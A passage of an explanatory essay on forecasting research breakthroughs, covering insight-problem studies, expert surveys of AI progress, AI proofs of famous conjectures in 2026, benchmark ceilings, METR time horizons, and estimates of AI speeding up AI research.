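On algebra problems, the ratings rose gradually during the last minute before a correct answer, but on insight problems they hardly rose until the answer came. The difference was modest. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured it with a correlation that is 0 if the type of problem makes no difference and 1 if the rise is always larger on non-insight problems. The correlation averaged 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. A value of 0.35 means that if someone solved one problem of each type, the ratings rose more on the algebra problem about 68% of the time, ignoring ties.

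An earlier study (Metcalfe, 1986) found a stronger pattern. On 78% of the puzzles people solved correctly, their ratings of how close they felt to the answer rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before they solved it. Ratings rose more gradually before wrong answers, so a growing feeling of closeness was partly a sign that the answer would be wrong.

People were also poor at predicting which insight problems they would solve. They expected to solve 59% but solved 34%, while for algebra problems they expected to solve 73% and solved 55%. When they ranked the problems from most to least solvable, the ranking was somewhat accurate for algebra (a correlation of 0.40) and nearly useless for insight problems (0.08). Ranking the problems by how many participants solved them was much more accurate, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.77 respectively. Other people's success rate was therefore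 a better guide than the solver's own feeling, but no such rate exists for an individual open problem because nobody has solved it.

Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. In *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018) found that closeness ratings rose more abruptly when people solved a riddle with an "Aha!" experience than without one. But in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016) showed 51 people videos of 32 magic tricks, asked them to work out how each was done, and found no difference in closeness ratings between solutions that people attributed to insight and those they did not. Findings about errors also conflict. In *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, Webb, Little and Cropper (2016) note that other research has found sudden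 solutions more likely to be correct than gradual ones, and suggest that different tasks or ways of measuring insight may explain the conflict.

These puzzles take minutes and have known answers, so they are only a loose model of research. Metcalfe and Wiebe also admit that they had no well-defined criterion for an insight problem, and propose defining one as a problem on which closeness ratings stay flat until the solution. By that definition, a problem has to be solved before a forecaster can know whether researchers would feel the solution coming.

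### How far AI researchers think they have come

Between 2012 and 2017, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked roughly 15 AI experts how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Most of the answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) were between 5% and 10%. The lowest was under 0.5%, for producing explanations that people can understand. Two experts said that constraint satisfaction (finding a combination of choices that obeys a set of rules) had already passed human level.

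AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turns such answers into dates by assuming that each subfield keeps its average past pace. An expert who said in 2012 that the field had come 5% of the way in the previous 20 years implied a total of 400 years. By 2020, 28 of those had passed, leaving 372, which was also the survey's median.

A larger survey in 2016 asked machine learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. Their answers implied much shorter times to human level, but these depended heavily on the researchers' experience.

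| Group | Responses | Median implied wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, at least 20 years in the field | About 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

Acceleration could explain part of the experience gap. Each researcher's implied wait is the remaining distance divided by the average pace of progress during their time in the field, and a veteran's average includes the slower early years. If the pace grows by 5% a year, the implied wait for someone with 20 years' experience will be about 40% longer than for someone with five, even if they agree on every fact.

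The actual gap was much larger. The waits, counted from 2016, when the researchers answered, were 146 years for those with at least 20 years' experience and 28 for those with less than ten, a ratio of about five. Even if all the progress had come in the last five years, the ratio between people with exactly 20 and five years' experience would be only four. So unless progress had been extremely concentrated in recent years, something else probably contributed. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may overrate recent progress. The two groups may also have worked in different subfields, and the more experienced group had only eight people, too few to settle the question.

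The surveys also asked whether progress was speeding up. In 2016, 67% said it was. AI Impacts gives two different counts for Hanson's survey. In the summary on its original page, only one expert, in the slowest-moving subfield, saw acceleration. In its later analysis, four of the nine who answered (44%) saw acceleration, three saw a steady pace and two saw a slowdown. The table on the original page also shows four. The summary was probably correct when AI Impacts published it in December 2014, since the other three reports of acceleration date from 2015 and 2016.

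Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the question in 2022 and 2023. They asked whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of each researcher's time in their area:

| Survey | Second half faster | First half faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% |

Extrapolating from the 2023 survey answers gave a median wait of 19 years for human-level performance in a researcher's own area. When respondents were asked directly about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they forecast a 50% chance within 24 years.

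Most researchers in all three surveys perceived a speed-up, but this is weak evidence that progress speeds up near a goal. The median respondent had spent only five years in the field, so many were comparing two periods of two or three years. They may have understood recent advances better than advances from their first years as students. Growing effort could also explain the answers, since AI research was gaining staff and computing power.

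### From a percentage to a date

These forecasts depend heavily on whether the pace is constant. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Kautz told Hanson that language research had covered 10% of the distance in 20 years. At a constant rate, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years.

But Kautz also said that progress was accelerating. Suppose the pace has grown by 5% a year and keeps growing at that rate. The distance covered after $T$ years is then proportional to $e^{0.05T}-1$, and the whole distance is ten times what was covered in the first 20 years:

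$$e^{0.05T}-1 = 10\,(e^{0.05\times 20}-1) \approx 17.2.$$

This gives a total $T$ of about 58 years, so 38 remain instead of 180. The table shows the remaining wait for other answers and growth rates.

| Share covered in 20 years | Constant pace | Pace grows 2% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 years | 176 | 83 | 45 |
| 5% | 380 years | 99 | 51 | 29 |
| 10% | 180 years | 69 | 38 | 22 |
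| 20% | 80 years | 42 | 25 | 15 |

If the pace of research is constant, the forecast depends almost entirely on the estimated percentage of the distance covered. If the pace grows by 5% a year, a field that has covered 5% needs only 13 years more than one that has covered 10%. The growth rate then matters more, and it is hard for people to estimate. In the 38-year case, the field covered 3.8% of the distance in the first decade and 6.2% in the second. An expert who rounds to the nearest 5% would report 5% for both decades, which implies a constant pace and a wait of 180 years.

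The 38-year figure also depends on the acceleration continuing. If the pace stayed at its current level, the remaining distance would take 114 years. Accounting for past acceleration therefore shortens the forecast by 66 years, and assuming that it will continue shortens it by another 76.

For language, even 38 years looks too long. Seven years after Kautz's answer, Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox* listed essay writing and the bar exam among the challenges AI had already mastered.

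Another problem with constant-pace forecasts is that a steady pace may depend on growing inputs. At its long-run pace, transistor density grows about 400-fold every 20 years. If AI needed that growth to cover 5% of the distance in 20 years, keeping up the pace for another 372 years would require chips about $10^{48}$ times as dense, which is physically impossible. Either progress would slow long before then, or the experts' percentages understate how much of the necessary growth in computing had already happened, as they would if the share complete grew exponentially.

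### Problems that grow as people solve them

The percentages are also reliable only if researchers know how large the problem is. Second Thoughts argues that the full size of some problems becomes clear only gradually, because people have to solve one part before they can see the next. Engineers could not learn how a driverless car would handle rubbish blowing across a road until the car could stay in its lane. It took millions of miles of driving for them to encounter fire crews, wet concrete, and people who put traffic cones on the bonnet to confuse the car. Similarly, cancer researchers found drugs that attacked tumours, then found that what worked for one patient failed for another, and realised that cancer was many diseases.

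Suppose a team knows of 100 tasks and completes ten a year. It might forecast that it will finish in ten years. But if every ten tasks it completes reveal eight new ones, the number of known tasks left falls by only two a year, and the team finishes after 50 years and 500 tasks.

| Years worked | Tasks completed | Tasks known so far | Apparent share done | Forecast of years left | Actual years left |
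|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 180 | 56% | 8 | 40 |
| 25 | 250 | 300 | 83% | 5 | 25 |
| 40 | 400 | 420 | 95% | 2 | 10 |
| 50 | 500 | 500 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The team works at a constant pace and counts its tasks correctly, yet it always waits five times as long as it forecasts. It could correct its forecasts by recording both how fast it completes tasks and how fast the list grows. Hanson did not ask about the list's growth. Veterans may give lower percentages partly because they have watched the list grow for longer.

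Problems can also turn out to be easier than they looked. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but programs did it with a much narrower method. Second Thoughts mentions this case but still concludes that extrapolations from current abilities are always likely to be too optimistic about AGI. That conclusion is too strong. The essay warned against assuming that language models would soon manage large-scale, open-ended creative work, and within about three years AI systems had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

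### Guesses about famous problems

In a lecture in about 1920, the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly said that there had been much recent progress on the Riemann hypothesis and that he hoped to live to see a proof. He is said to have added that the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody present would live to learn whether $2^{\sqrt{2}}$ is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The story goes back to Carl Ludwig Siegel, who was in the audience.

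| Problem | Hilbert's reported expectation | Solved | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | First | 2026 | 106 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Second | 1994 | 74 years |
| Whether $2^{\sqrt{2}}$ is transcendental | Last | 1930 | 10 years |

The order was exactly the reverse of what Hilbert expected. But with only three problems, a random ranking would be exactly backwards one time in six. Mathematicians also retell the story because Hilbert was wrong, and they might have forgotten a correct ranking. His reported reason is more informative than his score. He reportedly took recent progress on the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that a proof was near, but a century of further progress did not lead to one.

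William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has guessed several times when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he recalls that in 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years. OpenAI published a proof that October, so his 2016 guess was right, although he had abandoned it nine months earlier.

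### Polls on P versus NP

Gasarch has also polled his colleagues about P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. For example, a computer can easily check that 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every possibility. Most experts believe no fast method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (Hemaspaandra, 2012) introduces the second poll, which Gasarch compares with the first.

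| | 2002 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 100 | 152 |
| Believed that P ≠ NP | 61% | 83% |
| Expected an answer before 2100 | 62% | 53% |
| Expected an answer later, or never | 17% | 41% |
| Middle answer, leaving out "don't know" | 2030s | 2080s |

Gasarch's text gives the later group in 2012 as 63%, but his table shows that it was 63 people. Respondents had become more confident about the answer but less hopeful about seeing a proof. The median forecast was about fifty years later than it had been in the poll ten years earlier. Only 28 people answered both polls, so some of the change may be due to a different mix of respondents.

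Researchers had been even more optimistic in 1986, after several new results on the limits of computation. In his reply to the 2012 poll, the computer scientist Paul Beame recalled a 1986 magazine article in which two leading researchers expected an answer by 2000. One of them, Ronald Graham, said that a proof within three years would not surprise him. The typical expected wait grew from under 14 years in 1986 to between 30 and 40 in 2002 and about 70 in 2012. This pattern is even worse than the one in the task example, where the forecast wait shrinks. One likely reason is that theorists learned how much was missing when they proved that whole families of methods could not settle the question.

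Beame used a rule of thumb based on the problem's age. It was about 40 years old, so he would bet even money on a solution within the next 40 years. Scott Aaronson declined to guess even the order of magnitude, asking, "decades? centuries? millennia?" He argued that the date was unpredictable because a proof would depend on knowledge that nobody yet had.

### Aaronson and Fortnow in late 2026

By November 2026 Aaronson had changed his mind. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. His main reason was the proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. He had never expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. OpenAI had also found matching upper and lower bounds for the Fourier transform, one of the most widely used calculations in computing. Both companies had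 just proved VP ≠ VNP.

Lance Fortnow, who writes a blog with Gasarch, looked at the same results and did not change his forecast. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), published on 3 December, he repeated that he would not see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". Such a proof has to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every neural network of practical size, and Fortnow sees no good way to do that. Nine days earlier, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he had called the proof of VP ≠ VNP the year's most important result in the field so far.

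Fortnow had made the same prediction earlier in the year in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), partly because he saw a huge gap between the combinatorial problems that AI was then solving and the Millennium Prize problems. AI has since solved two of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that in 2022 he had not imagined AI finding proofs within five years, and said he had given up predicting what it would prove next. But he made an exception for P versus NP, which he thinks needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own.

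The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is evidence against that last point. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper almost unreadable but said it introduced a completely new and bizarre type of code. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. So AI can produce at least some techniques that a specialist did not expect, but this does not show that it can produce the ones P versus NP needs. Varun Kanade of Oxford told RBC-Ukraine, in *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, that the VP ≠ VNP results might bring a solution closer, but that it would probably still take new approaches.

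A reader of Fortnow's blog raised a different objection, arguing that if AI can soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, being sure that AI will fail is like being sure that people would fail for centuries. This argument is about how fast the solver can work, whereas Fortnow's forecast is mainly about how much work remains. Aaronson considers both, inferring from other hard proofs that either less work remains than he thought or AI can do it faster.

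In 2026, experts' sense that a problem was out of reach was a poor guide to how soon it would be solved. According to Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had better access to the new models than almost anyone, said he had never thought he would see one of the November results in his lifetime. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls that a dinner companion asked him, the evening before the Riemann proof became public, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied only that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

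That record weakens Fortnow's argument from the lack of an approach, but it doesn't make Aaronson's feeling reliable. Researchers were also optimistic in 1986 after a burst of new lower bounds, and P versus NP is still open forty years later. The better argument for Aaronson is that the recent burst spans many unrelated fields, which suggests a stronger solver rather than just a promising technique. Neither man has given a probability or a date. A proof in the next few years would show that Fortnow was wrong, but several more years without one would hardly count against either of them.

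## AI performance as it approaches human level or the top of a test

Researchers' guesses about how far AI has come are hard to check, but companies and outside evaluators test nearly every new model. AI progress has therefore been measured more often than progress on most problems in mathematics or engineering. Most tests have a maximum score, though, so when scores stop rising, AI progress may have slowed or the test may no longer be able to measure it.

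### One test from 39% to 94%

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, designed to be hard for anyone without a doctorate in the subject. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered about 39% correctly when the test came out in November 2023. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that the leading models scored about 75% in December 2024 and 85% in the autumn of 2025. Google then reported 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

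| Date | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 39% | – | −0.45 | – |
| December 2024 | 75% | 36 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| Autumn 2025 | 85% | 10 | 1.73 | 0.64 |
| November 2025 | 92% | 7 | 2.44 | 0.71 |
| February 2026 | 94% | 2 | 2.75 | 0.31 |

Scores rose by 36 points in the first 13 months and by 19 in the next 14. In log-odds the two gains are almost the same (1.55 and 1.65), so the slowdown in points may come entirely from the limit set by the test's maximum score.

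That conclusion weakens when we correct for guessing. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. If we count only the part of the score above 25%, the monthly gain in log-odds is about a quarter lower in the second period than in the first.

Faulty questions have the opposite effect, because a model that gives the right answer loses the mark if the official answer is wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contained an error. If 5% of the official answers in GPQA Diamond were wrong, a perfect model would score 95%. A score of 94% would then be one point from the top instead of six, and the monthly gain in log-odds would have risen by nearly 80% between the two periods.

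The same set of scores can show progress slowing, holding steady or speeding up, depending on assumptions about guessing and errors in the answer key. These assumptions matter most at the two ends of the scale. A score above the true ceiling probably means the model has seen the official answers or learned to predict the examiners' mistakes.

Different tests also give different speeds for the same period. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Those gains were 1.8 and 1.1 in log-odds, compared with 0.6 on GPQA Diamond over roughly the same months.

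### Joining tests into an index

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that these ceilings usually make it impossible to draw a long trend line. Models master a test soon after it appears, someone writes a harder one, and the scores on the two aren't comparable. Epoch AI's capability index is meant to solve this by putting many tests on one scale.

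The method, item response theory, comes from school and psychological testing. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best match all the recorded results. Take an easy test with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 4, both with a discrimination of 1:

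| Model's ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

The second and third models score almost the same on the easy test but clearly differently on the hard one. The scores of models that have taken both tests show how much harder one test is than the other. A new model can then skip the easy test and still get a score on the common scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that Anthropic has an internal version covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

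An index can continue to rise only while someone writes harder tests.

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures. It fitted eight types of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and tested how well each predicted the following six months. On the three measures that had sped up, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier types. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and companies train them heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Their arrival in 2024 brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep.

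The exception was WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its data best, although only about a year of the data comes from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so supply the rewards for training. This suggests that a new training method caused the acceleration, because there is no obvious reason why nearing some general goal would speed up progress mainly on tasks with checkable answers. Still, several continuously accelerating curves fitted the data nearly as well as the two lines.

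### Crossing the human range

Human performance is another natural marker. AI Impacts has measured how long machines took to go from beginner level to surpassing the best people.

| Skill | Time to cross the human range | Approximate period |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | Around 1960 to the 2000s |
| Go | More than 30 years | 1980s to 2017 |
| Recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet) | About 3 years, from an untrained to a trained person | 2012 to 2015 |

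These times depend mostly on how wide the human range is. In chess, a beginner might have an Elo rating of 800 and a world champion over 2,800. Elo is a log-odds scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Crossing those 2,000 points in 49 years means gaining an average of 41 points a year.

Chess programs have kept improving at a similar pace since they overtook people. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks the program Stockfish on fixed hardware and finds a gain of about 675 points from 2013 to 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. This rate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because faster computers contributed to the earlier gains and games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences. But neither rate gives any indication that human level was a barrier or that progress sped up near it.

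The range for recognising photographs was much narrower, since it ran only from an untrained person to a trained one. AI crossed it as deep neural networks were arriving, so the three years this took also reflect a change of method.

Forecasting world events is a more recent case. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025 and by almost nothing a year later. The gap stayed near zero on questions from May to August 2026, when the two teams were statistically tied. AI may need more time to pull ahead, but both teams may also be close to the limit of what anyone can predict about these questions, and nobody knows where that limit is.

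### METR's time horizons

Time horizons have no maximum score, because tasks can always be longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how they are measured. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits an S-curve relating the model's success rate to the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, which the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

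The table uses the values in Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, for the models before Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |
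| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 16 hours or more | Too uncertain |

In January 2026, before the last two models came out, METR calculated a doubling time of 197 days for the period since 2019 and 131 days for models since 2023. The shrinking intervals in the table may not reflect further acceleration, because METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The latest doubling time would be about eight months, the slowest in the table, if the true figure were 5 hours, and six weeks if it were 66.

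The range is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Time horizons have no ceiling in principle, but the available tasks limit what can be measured, so acceleration is hardest to detect at the long time horizons people most want to know about.

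Goel's *How to game the METR plot* also points out that only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered most for the models of 2025, on subjects that companies could deliberately train for. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that about 34% of the tasks in the main source have public solutions. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability. He has a point about the level of the time horizon, since Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

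The bias affects the measured pace of progress mainly if it has changed over time. If developers put growing effort into training on this type of task, horizons would rise faster than general ability. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, which limits how much of the trend such training could explain. However, METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen.

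### The argument that doublings get easier

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, relies partly on the idea that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. Long tasks need skills that short ones don't, such as planning, checking one's work and recovering from mistakes. But a person who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones may require more. If AI learns skills at a steady rate, each doubling should therefore take less time than the last. On this view, progress speeds up as AI gets closer to having all the skills it needs.

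Suppose that doubling the horizon from one hour to two takes ten new skills, the next doubling takes nine, and so on down to one. A company that adds 2.5 skills a month completes the first doubling in four months and all ten in 22 months. At four months each, ten doublings would have taken 40 months. The tenth doubling brings the horizon to about 1,000 hours. No skills are missing at that point, so the AI can handle tasks of any length.

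Supporters also argue that AI's time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if AI is ever to match people on projects of every length, because exponential growth never reaches an unlimited horizon. That is true, but it doesn't show that the faster growth has begun, or that it will begin at horizons of hours rather than years.

The forecast behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one. If the first takes $d$ months, the total for infinitely many doublings is

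$$d\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots) = 10\,d.$$

With $d$ at four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) objected that this date hardly depends on the current horizon. A model that could do only one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon as soon as one that could do a day's work, if both horizons were doubling equally fast. titotal also argued that the curve matched past horizons poorly when extended backwards, and that many curves with very different futures could fit so few data points. METR's own comparison supports the point about the poor match with past horizons. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which, like the criticised curve, reaches infinity at a finite date.

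One detail in METR's data supports the argument better. If an AI agent had a constant chance of a fatal error in every hour of work, doubling its horizon would require halving its failure rate, as in the argument about nines of reliability for self-driving cars. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5 instead of the actual 27. METR also found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So models seem to fail because they lack skills that particular tasks need, rather than at random in proportion to length. That fits the idea of missing skills, but doesn't show that longer tasks add fewer of them. Projects lasting months may need skills that short tasks never exercise, such as settling disagreements between colleagues, and companies have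 fewer examples of such projects to train on.

Data since March 2025 favour a faster trend, but they don't show that doublings get steadily easier, because Epoch AI's pair of straight lines explains the shorter doubling times with a single change in 2024. Distinguishing the two explanations would require accurate measurements of time horizons well above 16 hours. The doubling time should keep shrinking if doublings get easier, but settle at a lower value if a new method caused a single step.

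Evidence from real work gives the argument less support. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses records of how OpenAI uses AI internally. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is only four months of data from one company, and staff may give better models harder work. But real tasks are often unclear and connected to other people's work, so the models may lack skills that METR's self-contained tasks don't measure.

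### More computing and better data

AI progress can also speed up because companies put more resources into it, whether or not it is close to any goal. Some of these resources go into training and some into answering, since a reasoning model can use much more computing on each problem. A comment under Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests comparing how fast running costs and time horizons double. If costs double faster, longer horizons may mostly reflect higher spending per task.

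Better training data is easy to overlook as an input. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public methods and data sets of successive years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments used far less computing than a leading model does, so the proportions could differ at full scale.

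### AI that does AI research

The other main explanation is feedback, where AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has worked out when this process would accelerate without any growth in computing. Each doubling of cumulative research input must more than double the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do.

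Let $I$ be all the research so far and $S$ the quality of the software, with

$$S \propto I^{\,r} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dI}{dt} \propto S.$$

The second relation assumes that AI does all the research, so software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. The time to double $I$ is then proportional to $I^{1-r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and $r$ is 1.2, the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. If $r$ is 0.7, they take 14.8, 18.2 and 22.4 months, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI researchers improve.

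This acceleration can begin when the solver becomes good enough, regardless of any goal or where the top of the scale is. Nothing in the equations makes it stop near human level.

Measuring $r$ is difficult because some improvements work only on a large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone who credits the whole gain to research will overestimate what research can achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks the error is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing doesn't grow much in that time. He wants them to publish those measurements so others can check.

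Public evidence from mid-2026 showed little sign of strong feedback. METR found that reports of software security flaws had risen sharply that year, but seven records of algorithmic efficiency showed no clear acceleration. One of the seven tracked the exponent of matrix multiplication, which OpenAI's model lowered to its final value within two months. The lack of clear acceleration in public records was therefore poor evidence about later progress.

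A more direct test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and some of the others made none. METR started them from a version that people had already improved 78 times, where further gains were hard to find.

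### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The main finding, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and thought AI assistance had caused most of it.

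Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic would have sped up by less than a fifth without AI. METR judges the total speed-up to be between 1.3 and 3 times when it allows for more kinds of error. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

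The estimate is also sensitive to where the faster period begins. Using data available in April, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds a speed-up of 1.86 times if the period begins at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it begins at Opus 4.6, the next model. So few models fall in the faster period that a single strong one can make the line steep.

That strong model was Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that someone who looked only at public models could see Mythos as one step up on an otherwise unchanged trend, but the unreleased models that METR included don't fit that account. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) finds that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the chart well.

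Anthropic's staff believed AI had helped far more than this, saying in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even a true twelvefold gain on individual tasks would not necessarily speed up a whole company, because experiments still take time and computing power. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made a more careful calculation from Anthropic's report that contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. He concludes that each researcher's total output had more than doubled, provided the code was as good as before, but some of his colleagues disagree.

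The blogger nostalgebraist challenges METR's explanation in a November 2026 entry of *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which separates the public index by company. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be a delayed effect of large-scale reasoning training, which most people accept as the cause of OpenAI's.

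These dates are also evidence against nearness as the cause. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a capability score of 127 to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model just before the company's progress sped up. Anthropic reached about 130 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in mid-2024, but its progress didn't speed up for more than a year after that. If progress sped up whenever AI reached a certain level, both companies should have sped up at about the same score.

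A combined trend can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd shows this with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share grew, total revenue growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, compares models by their pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on any set of exam questions. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among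 about 2.7 equally likely tokens at every step, and 0.76 to choosing among about 2.1.

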